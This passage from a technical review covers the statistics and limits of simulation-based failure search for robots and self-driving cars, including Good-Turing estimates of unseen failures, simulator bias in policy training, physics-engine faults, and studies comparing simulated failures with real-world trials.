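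The failing share is a share of the search space's volume, so it equals the failure probability only if every combination of angles within the chosen ranges is equally likely in operation, and only for the simulated plane. The F-16 test had three parameters, and Pedrielli and colleagues left larger problems to future work. Part-X can also analyze runs from an earlier search, and this would show a developer which regions the earlier search left undecided.

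### Estimating what is still unseen

Even when a search finds failures, developers want to know how many other kinds remain. Biologists have the same problem when they count species in a rainforest. If many species in their sample appear only once, they have probably missed many others.

Suppose 300 independent random failures of a walking robot fall into 12 patterns, three of which occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure shows a new pattern is

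$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{3}{300} = 1\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of patterns seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of failures. To see why, take any one failure out of the sample and ask whether its pattern occurs among the other 299. For three of the 300 failures it does not, so each of these would have been new if it had come last. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented the method while breaking German naval codes.

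Another formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen patterns as roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of patterns seen exactly once and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. With three patterns seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is $9/4$, or about two more patterns.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies these methods to fuzzing, which tries to crash software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. When there are no crashes to count, he counts the different paths the software takes through its code. A new kind of crash would also be a new path, so the probability of finding a new path is an upper bound on the probability of finding a crash.

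In his example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours without a crash. It had exercised 447 paths only once, which gives a probability of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours, this estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths was less stable. The counts at 12 hours give a total of about 6,370, but after a week the estimate was 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392.

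For independent runs, the $3/n$ rule would give a much lower bound on the crash probability, about 5 in 100 million after 12 hours. Species estimates are therefore more useful for judging whether testing is still producing new behavior. A developer of a walking robot could count patterns of contacts and stumbles in the same way, even if the robot never fell.

The estimates assume independent runs from a fixed distribution, and they cover only what the search can generate, as Böhme states for his fuzzer. Someone also has to decide which runs count as the same kind, and a finer grouping raises the estimate because more kinds occur only once.

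The usual estimators of remaining risk assume that tests come from a fixed distribution, which isn't true of an adaptive search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the estimators then greatly underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing even though reaching the intended level of risk would take orders of magnitude more tests. Humeniuk and colleagues sorted collisions into about 12 patterns per driving policy, but a trained adversary and a genetic algorithm produced those collisions, so they can't show how many patterns remain.

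New behaviors that appear together cause the opposite error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a constructed example in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of code sections seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or about 10, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such section. There are three such runs, so the estimate is 3 percent. A robot's first stumble could cause a similar jump, because it may produce many unfamiliar contacts at once.

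### Statistical model checking of learned policies

Statistical model checking uses random runs to test whether a system's probability of violating its specification is at most a given value. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) made it part of training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. Their program begins with a small region of starting states in which a simple controller is provably safe if the system follows a linear model. It trains a neural policy for that region, then tests it on new random starting states.

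If a run breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward, the program adds that case to the training set, retrains the policy and starts the test again from zero. By the earlier formula, about 460 runs without a violation give 99 percent confidence that the probability of a violation in any one run is at most 1 percent. Once a policy passes, the program enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process until it can't find a policy that passes for any larger region.

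Curcio and colleagues tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart and on a quadrotor. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the original for the cart and pole, and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart and pole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so if these are ratios of volume, both regions grew by an average of about 57 percent in each dimension. Four policies trained with more common reinforcement learning methods failed the test even in the original regions, with violation rates of about 3 to 48 percent.

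Repeated testing weakens the guarantee somewhat. A policy that violates its limits slightly more than 1 percent of the time has almost a 1 percent chance of passing each test. If ten such policies were tested in turn, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 10 percent, unless the program made later tests stricter. A violation rate of 1 percent is also high for a robot that works all day.

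The two quadrotor policies from the first stage of training passed the test for the original region, but neither could complete a flight course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to resemble the real aircraft. The final policies completed the course there and on the real drone, even in the wind from a powerful fan. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for a policy to work outside the simulator where it learned. But the final policies had also trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

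The simple controller, whose safety proof assumed a linear model, failed on the real drone when the fan was on. Curcio and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mismatch between the model and the real aircraft.

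## How a shared simulator limits what the search can find

Like the safety proof for Curcio and colleagues' simple controller, the results of a search apply only to the model it uses. This limitation is more serious if the policy was also trained in that model.

### Where simulated and real failures overlap

Each condition in which a robot might work is a combination of floor, load, push and sensor error. Under each one, the policy either fails or copes in the simulator, and either fails or copes in reality.

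| | Fails in reality | Copes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in the simulator** | The search can find it | False alarm |
| **Copes in the simulator** | Missed failure | No failure |

If $F_{\text{sim}}$ is the set of conditions that cause failures in the simulator and $F_{\text{real}}$ the set that causes real ones, the largest share of real failures that any search can find is

$$\frac{|F_{\text{sim}} \cap F_{\text{real}}|}{|F_{\text{real}}|}.$$

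A better search algorithm gets closer to this limit but cannot raise it. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), about a third of the disturbances that made a physical robot fail had looked harmless in simulation. Missed failures and false alarms need not be equally common. In paired tests of robot arms in *SO-101 Bench* (2026), 57 runs succeeded in simulation but failed in reality, and 10 did the reverse.

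Suppose a walking robot slips on any floor with a friction coefficient below 0.35. The coefficient is the largest sideways force a foot can withstand before it slides, divided by the weight on the foot. When a foot starts to slide, the policy reduces the sideways force, but the real motors respond a few milliseconds late and the foot slides too far. The simulator doesn't model this delay, so the simulated robot recovers on every floor down to 0.20.

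A search over floors from 0.10 to 1.00 will find the falls below 0.20. More runs will locate the simulated limit more precisely, but every floor between 0.20 and 0.35 will still pass. If the engineers run 3,000 random tests in this range, all will succeed, and the $3/n$ rule will put the failure rate below 0.1 percent, although the real robot will fall on every one of these floors. The engineers could add a safety margin, but they would need to know how wrong the simulator is to choose a margin of 0.15. If the simulator had instead put the limit at 0.45, floors between 0.35 and 0.45 would produce false alarms.

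A simulator can match a robot's overall success rate and still be wrong about which conditions make the robot fail. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports this problem in seven learned world models, which are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will see.

### Training favors policies that the errors flatter

Unlike testing a handwritten controller, training a policy steers it towards the places where the simulator is wrong, because training keeps whatever raises the simulated score. The score therefore overestimates how well the policy performs in reality. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this overestimate the simulation optimization bias in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*.

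Suppose a team trains 100 policies that would all succeed 90 percent of the time in reality. The simulator's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the team keeps the policy with the best score. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, the highest and lowest of 100 draws lie 5.015 standard deviations apart on average. By symmetry, the highest lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy scores about 95 percent. With only three policies, it would score about 91.7 percent.

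*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for decisions in general, where people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. The simulator's error for a given policy is the same every time, so new trials don't correct it as they would random noise. A million more runs in that simulator would only confirm the 95 percent, while a second simulator with unrelated errors would give 90 on average.

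In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \ \ge\ 0,$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the true expected return of a policy with network weights $\theta$, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is its average return over $n$ versions of the simulator with randomly drawn parameters. In the example, the first term is 95 and the second is 90. They also prove that the expected bias does not grow as $n$ increases, which is an argument for domain randomization. However, the proof assumes that reality is one of the worlds the simulator can draw. If the simulator has no actuator delay, none of the $n$ versions has one.

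The figure of 2.5 standard deviations holds only if the policies' errors are unrelated. If they share three quarters of the error variance, for example because they all benefit from the missing delay, selection adds only about 1.25 standard deviations, although the shared error still raises all their simulated scores. But unlike picking from 100 finished policies, training changes the weights over thousands of updates, each aimed at a higher simulated score, so it can move towards an error that no randomly chosen policy would exploit.

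Training also removes the failures that a search could have found. Suppose an early policy fails in 100 real conditions, and the simulator reproduces 80 of them. Further training eliminates 72 of those 80 but none of the other 20, because the simulator doesn't penalize them. The policy now fails in 28 conditions instead of 100, but only 8 of the 28 failures occur in the simulator, so the share that a search can find has dropped from 80 to 29 percent. Retraining on the failures the search finds would reduce that share further. The drop may be smaller in practice because training sometimes prevents failures that the simulator does not show, as when Zhang and colleagues' humanoid tripped less often on thin ridges.

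### Falls that a learned simulator did not predict

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) measured this effect in an extreme case, where the simulator was a neural network. That network, the Robotic World Model, predicts the next state of the robot ANYmal D from its recent states and joint commands. A policy can train on these predictions, or "imagined" runs, without a physics engine.

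Singh rebuilt the model and trained three versions on the developers' published recording, which contains 200 seconds of simulated walking and no falls. Policies trained in these versions earned imagined returns of 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers' released version. Singh then ran the policies in a conventional physics simulation. The three with higher imagined returns fell in all 80 episodes, while the policy trained in the released version fell in 10 percent.

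At most one of 512 imagined episodes with these three policies had ended in a fall. The network that predicts the end of an episode had no falls in its training data. Even when it received the true history just before a real fall, it predicted that fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

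Singh did not run a falsification search, but one that looked for predicted falls would have found very little in these simulators. The simulator's own uncertainty estimate would have been of limited help. In the developers' design, five predictors share one network, and their disagreement showed fairly well which predictions were worse than others but greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes lay within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate.

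Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the problem either. One simulator, trained on six million steps of new data, predicted recorded motion more accurately than the released version at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet the developers' policy fell in 39 percent of this simulator's imagined episodes, but in only one of 80 episodes in the physics simulation. A search in this simulator would have returned many false alarms. Singh also trained 18 copies of the released version briefly on data from the physics simulation. All 18 became more accurate at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that could not walk properly.

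The best predictor of which copies would produce walking policies was how well the developers' policy followed its commands when run inside each copy. Singh warns that this check may only measure how much a copy differs from the original. It also requires a policy that already works.

The audit has a narrow scope. Singh, its only author, ran nothing on hardware and used a hand-built MuJoCo model as "reality". Training on a laptop was so short that even the best policies in the main study fell in 31 to 45 percent of episodes. A physics engine's errors are also unlikely to be this large, because the fall of an unbalanced robot follows from its equations and doesn't have to be learned from examples. But training found behavior that the simulator wrongly rewarded, which is the same cause that Muratore and colleagues describe for physics simulators.

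### A known fall that the simulator could not reproduce

Engineers can correct a simulator with data from the real robot. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) tied a spring to one leg of a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, and recorded 64 four-second runs. They then trained a small network to add a correcting torque to the affected joint in simulation, until the simulated joint positions, speeds and actions had roughly the same distribution as the real ones. Before the correction, the robot drifted by about two meters in some four-second walks and could not walk to one side. After they retrained its controller in the corrected simulator, it could walk to that side, and its worst drift was about half a meter.

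The same approach failed on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. The robot consistently fell when told to walk backward, so the recordings contained no successful backward walking. The optimizer found no correction that reproduced the fall in simulation. Policies retrained in the adapted simulator failed in the same way as the original policy.

Dao and Fern explain why adding recordings of the falls would not solve this. A robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, so recordings of falls with the same cause may look very different. The optimizer can also match the recordings with any change that makes the simulated robot fall, even a physically absurd one. Retraining would then prepare the policy for the wrong problem.

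The researchers had seen Digit fall repeatedly before they adapted the simulator, yet the simulation still did not reproduce those falls. A search there might have found backward falls after hard pushes, but it could not have shown that the robot falls when nobody pushes it.

### The search exploits errors too

A search is also an optimizer, but it looks for low scores. Among 100 disturbances that are equally harmless in reality, the one with the lowest simulated score looks worse than it is by about 2.5 standard deviations of the simulator's error. A powerful search will therefore tend to find false alarms. Some come from the disturbance model, as with the aircraft encounters in which the simulated pilots received no traffic warnings, and others come from faults in the physics engine.

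*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a fault in PhysX, a physics engine that several robot benchmarks use. In one run, a robot arm puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although the robot is not touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records this as a failure of the policy.

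The fault is a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. Very small triangles, which occur in the geometry of thin walls, fall below it, and the engine then detects an overlap between the can and a wall it isn't touching. The typical false overlap was 21.5 millimeters. The engine pushes overlapping objects apart within one 4-millisecond step, which for that distance takes a speed of 5.4 meters per second.

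LingBot-VA, the most-tested policy, failed 44 times on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures contained an unexplained jump of this kind. Nineteen successful runs also contained one, because a can thrown out of the basket sometimes lands back in it. With a smaller threshold, no jumps occurred in 100 new runs, and the policy succeeded in 98 of them, compared with 89 before.

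These were ordinary benchmark runs. A search for the object positions with the lowest success rate would probably have concentrated on thin-walled baskets and reported a weakness in the policy's grasping or placing. Running the scene in another engine would have cast doubt on that explanation. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket without a robot, PhysX ejected it in 91 percent of them and MuJoCo in 5 percent.

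### Checking the simulator for faults

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a program that records every physics step and flags objects that start moving at a contact faster than gravity or the robot could have made them move. An object that drops from a height $h$ reaches a speed of $\sqrt{2gh}$, and the program allows up to 1.5 times that speed. After a drop of 20 centimeters, it would flag anything faster than about 3 meters per second. The program can then replay the run exactly, with the same motor commands and one engine setting changed. If the outcome changes, it depended on that setting as well as the policy's commands. The monitor adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computation to every step, so a team running a large search might replay only the failures through it.

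A different check uses equations that must hold throughout a run. If a simulator reports a joint angle as a sine and a cosine, their squares must add up to 1. The tip of a jointed arm must be where the joint angles put it, and without motors or friction, the total energy must stay constant. These relations are polynomial invariants, meaning formulas built from sums and products that stay fixed as the system moves. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, use them in two stages:

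1. The program measures how badly the simulated data violate each known relation and compares this with the normal variation in a healthy simulator. This shows which relation is broken.
2. It recovers the relation that the suspect simulator actually follows, then changes one physical parameter at a time in the correct formula to see which change explains the difference. It might find that a link's mass is 1.3 instead of 1.0.

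The program was tested on 15 faults planted in simulations of two simple jointed arms. With noise-free data, it detected all 15, identified the broken relation each time, and raised no false alarms on two fault-free simulators. It also correctly identified the faulty parameter in all seven cases where a parameter caused the fault. With a small amount of noise, it detected 12 faults and identified two of the seven faulty parameters.

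Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared 350 pairs of released versions of widely used simulation software. They found no changes in the physics, but they found a mistake in Reacher, a simulated two-link arm. Its observation combines current joint angles with a fingertip position from slightly earlier in the step. The resulting error, about six billionths, is too small to affect training. In Acrobot, a standard swinging arm, the simulated energy drifts so much at the usual time step that the program could not identify even a 30 percent error in a link's mass or length.

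The method needs the correct equations as a reference, and its current form excludes walking robots because their feet keep making and breaking contact. SimuGuard handles contact but checks for only a few kinds of artifact. Neither would detect the missing actuator delay, because a simulator with instant motors can satisfy all its equations without producing artifacts such as a can flying out of a basket. These checks are therefore better at removing false alarms than at exposing missed failures.

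### What a shared simulator can still reveal

A simulator's builders write its equations but do not work out all the consequences, because there are far too many sequences of disturbances for them to examine. A search can therefore still find surprises, such as the attack near the stairs that Shi and colleagues found with their adversary.

An error in the simulator also matters only where it changes the outcome. The simulator that puts the friction limit at 0.20 instead of 0.35 still correctly predicts a fall on a floor at 0.15, which is below both limits. A counterexample far inside the failing region is therefore more likely to be real than one at its edge. Engineers can check how far a counterexample is from the edge by weakening the disturbance until the simulated robot stops falling. If the robot falls only at one exact value of a setting, a small error in the simulator could account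 for the result.

Professional robot testers see some value in such searches. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), half of the participants found the scenarios from a search tool called Surrealist more challenging than their usual manual tests. They also said that the failures matched those they had seen on real robots. Since the testers recognized the failures, this is better evidence that the failures are realistic than that they are new. One participant still wanted to repeat the tests on a real robot.

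### Disturbances as stand-ins for unmodeled causes

A search can sometimes reveal the effect of a cause that is missing from the simulator, because a robot's motion depends on the forces acting on it and not on where they come from. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, start from the equation that a simulator solves at each step. With slightly simplified notation, it is

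$$M\ddot{q} + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_{\text{gap}}(s).$$

The left side contains the simulator's terms for inertia, motion-dependent forces, gravity and contact, and $\ddot{q}$ is the acceleration of the joints. Cha and colleagues show that changing a simulator parameter, such as a limb's mass, has the same effect as leaving the simulator unchanged and adding a torque $\tau_{\text{gap}}$ that depends on the robot's state $s$. The simulator's equations restrict the form of this torque. A disturbance that the search sets directly is not restricted this way, so it can also reproduce the effects of causes for which the simulator has no parameter.

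The actuator delay in the friction example is such a cause. If the motors respond $\delta$ seconds late, the torque error at time $t$ is $\tau_{\text{motor}}(t-\delta) - \tau_{\text{motor}}(t)$. Suppose the policy reacts to a slip by changing the torque in one joint at 1,000 newton-meters per second, and the delay is 10 milliseconds. The error is then 10 newton-meters. A search that may set torque errors of up to 15 newton-meters at every step can reproduce the late reaction and make the robot slip on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.30, even if the search's designers added those errors to represent worn gears. The counterexample won't identify the delay as the cause, so the engineers still have to find it, but they learn that this floor may be unsafe.

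If no sequence of torque errors up to 15 newton-meters can topple the robot in the simulator, then no cause that acts only through such errors can topple it there, including causes nobody has thought of. A finite search can't prove that no such sequence exists, but a strong adversary's failure to find one is evidence about all such causes, even those the engineers didn't list.

A stand-in has to vary in the right way. Cha and colleagues tested this in training rather than in a search. They trained policies for a simulated humanoid, TOCABI, with three kinds of variation. They then added a spring to every joint, which none of the policies had encountered. The table shows the average walking speed in meters per second for a commanded speed of 0.8.

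| Variation during training | Normal joints | Joints with springs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator parameters and random pushes | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Random forces and motor strength | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Torques that depend on the robot's state | 0.83 | 0.36 |

A spring's torque depends on how far the joint has bent, so varying masses and friction cannot imitate it. Random forces also lack this dependence. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) describes random forces as a way to expose a policy to more varied states, without adapting it to different dynamics. The third method used a small neural network with random weights, redrawn for every episode, to turn the robot's state into torques. None of these networks was designed to act like a spring, but each produced torques that changed consistently with the robot's movement.

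The stand-in must also be strong enough. Each spring had a stiffness of 250 newton-meters per radian, so a bend of only 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) produced 50 newton-meters, the largest torque error that the third method used in training. Larger bends produced more torque than that, which may partly explain why the speed still fell by more than half.

The results followed the same order on the physical TOCABI robot, which weighs about 100 kilograms. Every policy trained with varied parameters fell on a soft gym mat six centimeters thick. Some of the policies trained with random forces finished the walk, as did all of those trained with state-dependent torques.

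The search's disturbances must therefore be able to change during the run and respond to the robot. Otomo and colleagues' constant torque errors could not imitate a spring or a delay. An adversary like Shi and colleagues', which observes the robot and acts fifty times a second, could imitate either if it controlled the joint torques. Such an adversary can still miss failures if its actions are too limited. One that could push ANYmal to only one side did not expose the weakness on the other.

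Some causes of failure have no equivalent among the available disturbances. Glare on a camera changes the policy's input images, which no torque error can reproduce. A bending limb moves the foot without changing any joint angle. When radio packets go missing and a safe-stop routine takes over, the policy no longer controls the robot, so disturbing its motors does not show what the robot will do. A search can include such causes only if someone adds image changes, flexible limbs or the safe-stop routine to the simulation.

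Freer disturbances also produce more false alarms. A search that can choose any torque error up to 15 newton-meters will pick the most harmful sequence, even if no real delay or worn gear would ever produce it. The simulated robot may then fall on floors where the real one is safe. Engineers can set the limit by measuring how far the real robot's motion departs from the simulation, but those measurements come from movements the robot can already perform. For Digit, they included no successful backward walking, the movement for which the simulator most needed correcting.

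## What happened when simulated failures were tried in reality

An engineer can find out whether a simulated failure is a false alarm by recreating its conditions around the real robot. Shi and colleagues did this with ANYmal's orientation errors, and Goel and colleagues did it with 3D-printed objects. Both teams tried only a few cases, because hardware trials take people and time and can break the robot.

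*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews how 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 compare simulation with reality. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap between the two, and the other 56 only measure it. The measurements fall into four categories: how closely simulated sensor data match real data, how the car drives, how it physically responds to commands, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one category, and three report all four. Measuring only how realistic the camera images look does not show whether a car that stops for a simulated pedestrian would also stop for a real one. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes, and eight report pass/fail results or how often a person had to take over. These counts do not include companies' unpublished tests.

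### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) rebuilt simulated tests on a closed track in California with a full-size car. The car ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, so its failure rates are out of date. The study is still useful because it reports every run, including runs of tests predicted to be safe in simulation.

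The researchers described the test in Scenic, a programming language for traffic situations. A Scenic program places objects relative to the road and gives a range for each detail that varies. Each run picks a value from each range. In this test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed in front of it, paused and walked on. The program varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before pausing (4 to 7 meters), and how long they paused (1 to 3 seconds).

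VerifAI, a falsification toolkit, drew 1,294 situations at random from the program and simulated them in a digital copy of the track. The specification required the centers of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 meters apart, so the robustness value was the smallest distance between them minus 2.5. VerifAI can also steer its search towards low values, but it did not do so here. About 2 percent of the situations were unsafe.

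The researchers chose seven situations for the track: two unsafe ones, three "marginal" ones that were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe ones, and two that were safe and surrounded by other safe ones. A motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Simulator's prediction | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
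|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of the predicted failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the other 15 runs, 14 (93.3 percent) were safe. If the simulator's predictions had been worthless, chance would have produced a split this uneven less than 1 percent of the time. However, that calculation treats all the runs as independent, and the eight runs of predicted failures came from only two tests.

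Only one of the other 15 runs was unsafe. In that run, the car came within 1.94 meters on the track, whereas it had kept 5.85 meters away in the simulation of the same test. Just one of the seven tests had a larger distance in simulation, so a team that used the robustness value alone would have considered this test one of the safest. The researchers had classed it as marginal because of its settings.

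Some of the disagreement comes from how the real tests were run, not from errors in the simulator. The platform could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. Small differences in timing may explain part of the spread between runs of the same test. In one case, the results ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 meters.

The software's logs suggested why the car failed. Before the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it kept switching between yielding and going first, and in the remaining one it predicted the pedestrian would walk around the car. People had chosen to test a hesitating pedestrian, so the simulations contributed only the timings that caused trouble. Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between the three settings and the unsafe runs, so a few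 hand-picked tests would probably not have shown which timings were dangerous.

### The same laps on a simulated and a physical car

Another older study, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), ran every test both in simulation and in reality, whatever the simulated result. It used the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale electric car that follows a lane by camera, on an 11-meter indoor track and in a simulated copy of it. Networks of three designs each drove one simulated lap and one real lap under each of 95 changes to the camera images (19 kinds at five strengths), which gave 285 pairs of laps. A lap failed if the car left the track, even briefly.

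| Change to the images | Pairs of laps | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Artificial rain, snow, fog or frost | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Compression, coarse pixels or distortion | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 |

The totals are close, but the results for some individual laps disagree. The published counts imply roughly the following pairs. The first row is approximate because two of the study's tables differ by one or two laps per network design.

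| | Failed on the real track | Succeeded on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed in simulation** | 181 | 18 |
| **Succeeded in simulation** | 25 | 61 |

About 9 percent of the simulated failures did not occur in reality. Of the 86 laps that succeeded in simulation, 25 (29 percent) failed in reality. These missed failures made up about 12 percent of all real failures, a fairly low share partly because many of the changes were strong enough to make the car fail in both settings.

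Stocco and colleagues trained each design twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the simulated and physical cars ran different policies. Some of the 25 missed failures may have come from a weaker network on the physical car rather than an error in the simulator.

They also attacked the networks with a faint image pattern, computed to push the steering to one side. The car failed in 32 of 36 simulated laps but in 22 of the matching real ones. No lap failed only in reality, so the simulation gave ten false alarms and missed no failures. Stocco and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variation and noise in real images, which make a precisely computed pattern less effective. A search that can adjust individual pixels may therefore produce more false alarms than one limited to broad changes such as dimmer light.

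In ordinary driving without image changes, the simulated and physical cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering commands. However, their distributions of lane position differed significantly, and the physical car followed a less smooth path. Comparing only the steering commands would have made the simulator look accurate.

A network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict which successful simulated laps would fail in reality. Stocco and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by running each network many times on the same image, with random parts switched off, and measuring how much the steering commands varied. Of the 86 laps that succeeded in simulation, they selected the 42 with above-median uncertainty. These included 21 of the 25 that failed in reality, whereas a random choice of 42 would have included about 12. A team could use this method to decide which simulated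 successes to try on hardware. Selecting laps by position in the lane did not work, so the result for uncertainty needs repeating on other robots.

### Looking for the failure in recorded images

Rebuilding a scene on a track is slow, and a suitable scene may already exist in recorded data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for finding such scenes. A developer describes the simulated failure as a Scenic program, and the algorithm finds real recordings that match it. The developer then runs the car's perception system on those recordings to see whether it fails there too.

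The algorithm works on labels, which give the position, heading and type of each object in a recorded scene. Suppose the program describes a car 4 to 10 meters ahead of the test car and outside any intersection. The algorithm checks whether the recording car was on a road, then whether it was heading in the road's direction, then whether another car was at the right distance ahead, and finally whether that car was outside an intersection. Each check goes to a solver, which determines whether a set of numerical conditions can all hold at once. After each successful check, the algorithm replaces the variable with its recorded value, which keeps the next problem small. It also matches recorded objects to objects in the program and ignores any extra ones.

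Kim and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of real drives with labels and maps. Their method covers only single moments, so it can confirm that a perception system overlooks a parked car but not that the overlooked car leads to a collision. It also compares only properties that appear in both the program and the labels. If the simulated failure depended on glare and the labels don't include glare, the matching images may test a different condition. The rarer a combination of conditions is, the less likely anyone has recorded it.

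### Recent trials with drones and small cars

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) tested Drone Response, a system for search-and-rescue drones. It examined the system's handwritten rules for switching between flight modes, not a learned controller. A program called SaFUZZ sends commands at varying moments of a simulated flight and checks whether the drone responds correctly. In one series of tests, a pilot asked for manual control during takeoff. The drone ignored all requests made within the first second, 65 percent of those made after one to five seconds, and none of those made later.

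The researchers confirmed seven mode-switching faults in discussions with the developers. They tried six of them on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. The drone again ignored the request for manual control during takeoff. In another test, it switched back and forth between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash.

Both false alarms involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. After a breach, the simulated drone did not switch to manual control when the pilot requested it, but the real one did. This suggests a fault in how the simulator handles geofences, so two out of six is a poor estimate of the false alarm rate for other kinds of failure. The four confirmed faults were easier to reproduce than a robot's fall would be, because they lie in software that runs much the same in simulation and on the drone, while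 a fall depends on contact forces that simulators only approximate.

On model cars, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the part of the simulation that causes such disagreements. They repeated the same driving tests in four setups, replacing simulated parts with real ones:

| Setup | Car's movement | Sensor data |
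|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Real test | Real | Real |

If a failure appears in full simulation but disappears when a real car drives, the simulated movement is the likely cause. If it disappears only when the sensor data become real, the likely cause is the simulated images. In hundreds of tests with two kinds of driving system, errors in the sensor data affected the car's behavior more than errors in its movement did. Mixed reality reproduced the real failures best. It would also let a team test a dangerous counterexample safely, because a virtual obstacle can't damage the car. However, these tests used slow indoor cars that steer by camera and depth sensor. Errors in movement and contact may matter more for walking robots.

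These results are more encouraging than the view in *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), the report of a 2023 workshop, that faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field. But researchers choose which simulated failures to try in reality. Fremont and colleagues left out a group of unsafe runs with long starting delays because their equipment could not easily reproduce them. Chambers and colleagues skipped one fault because they could not control GPS noise outdoors, and another because testing it might have crashed the drone.

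### Why follow-up trials reveal little about missed failures

Most hardware trials begin with a failure that the simulator has flagged. They can show that it was a false alarm, but they rarely test conditions that looked safe. Let $s$ be the share of conditions that fail in simulation, $h$ the share of those that also fail in reality, and $m$ the share of simulated successes that fail in reality. The simulator then misses this share of all real failures:

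$$\frac{(1-s)\,m}{s\,h + (1-s)\,m}.$$

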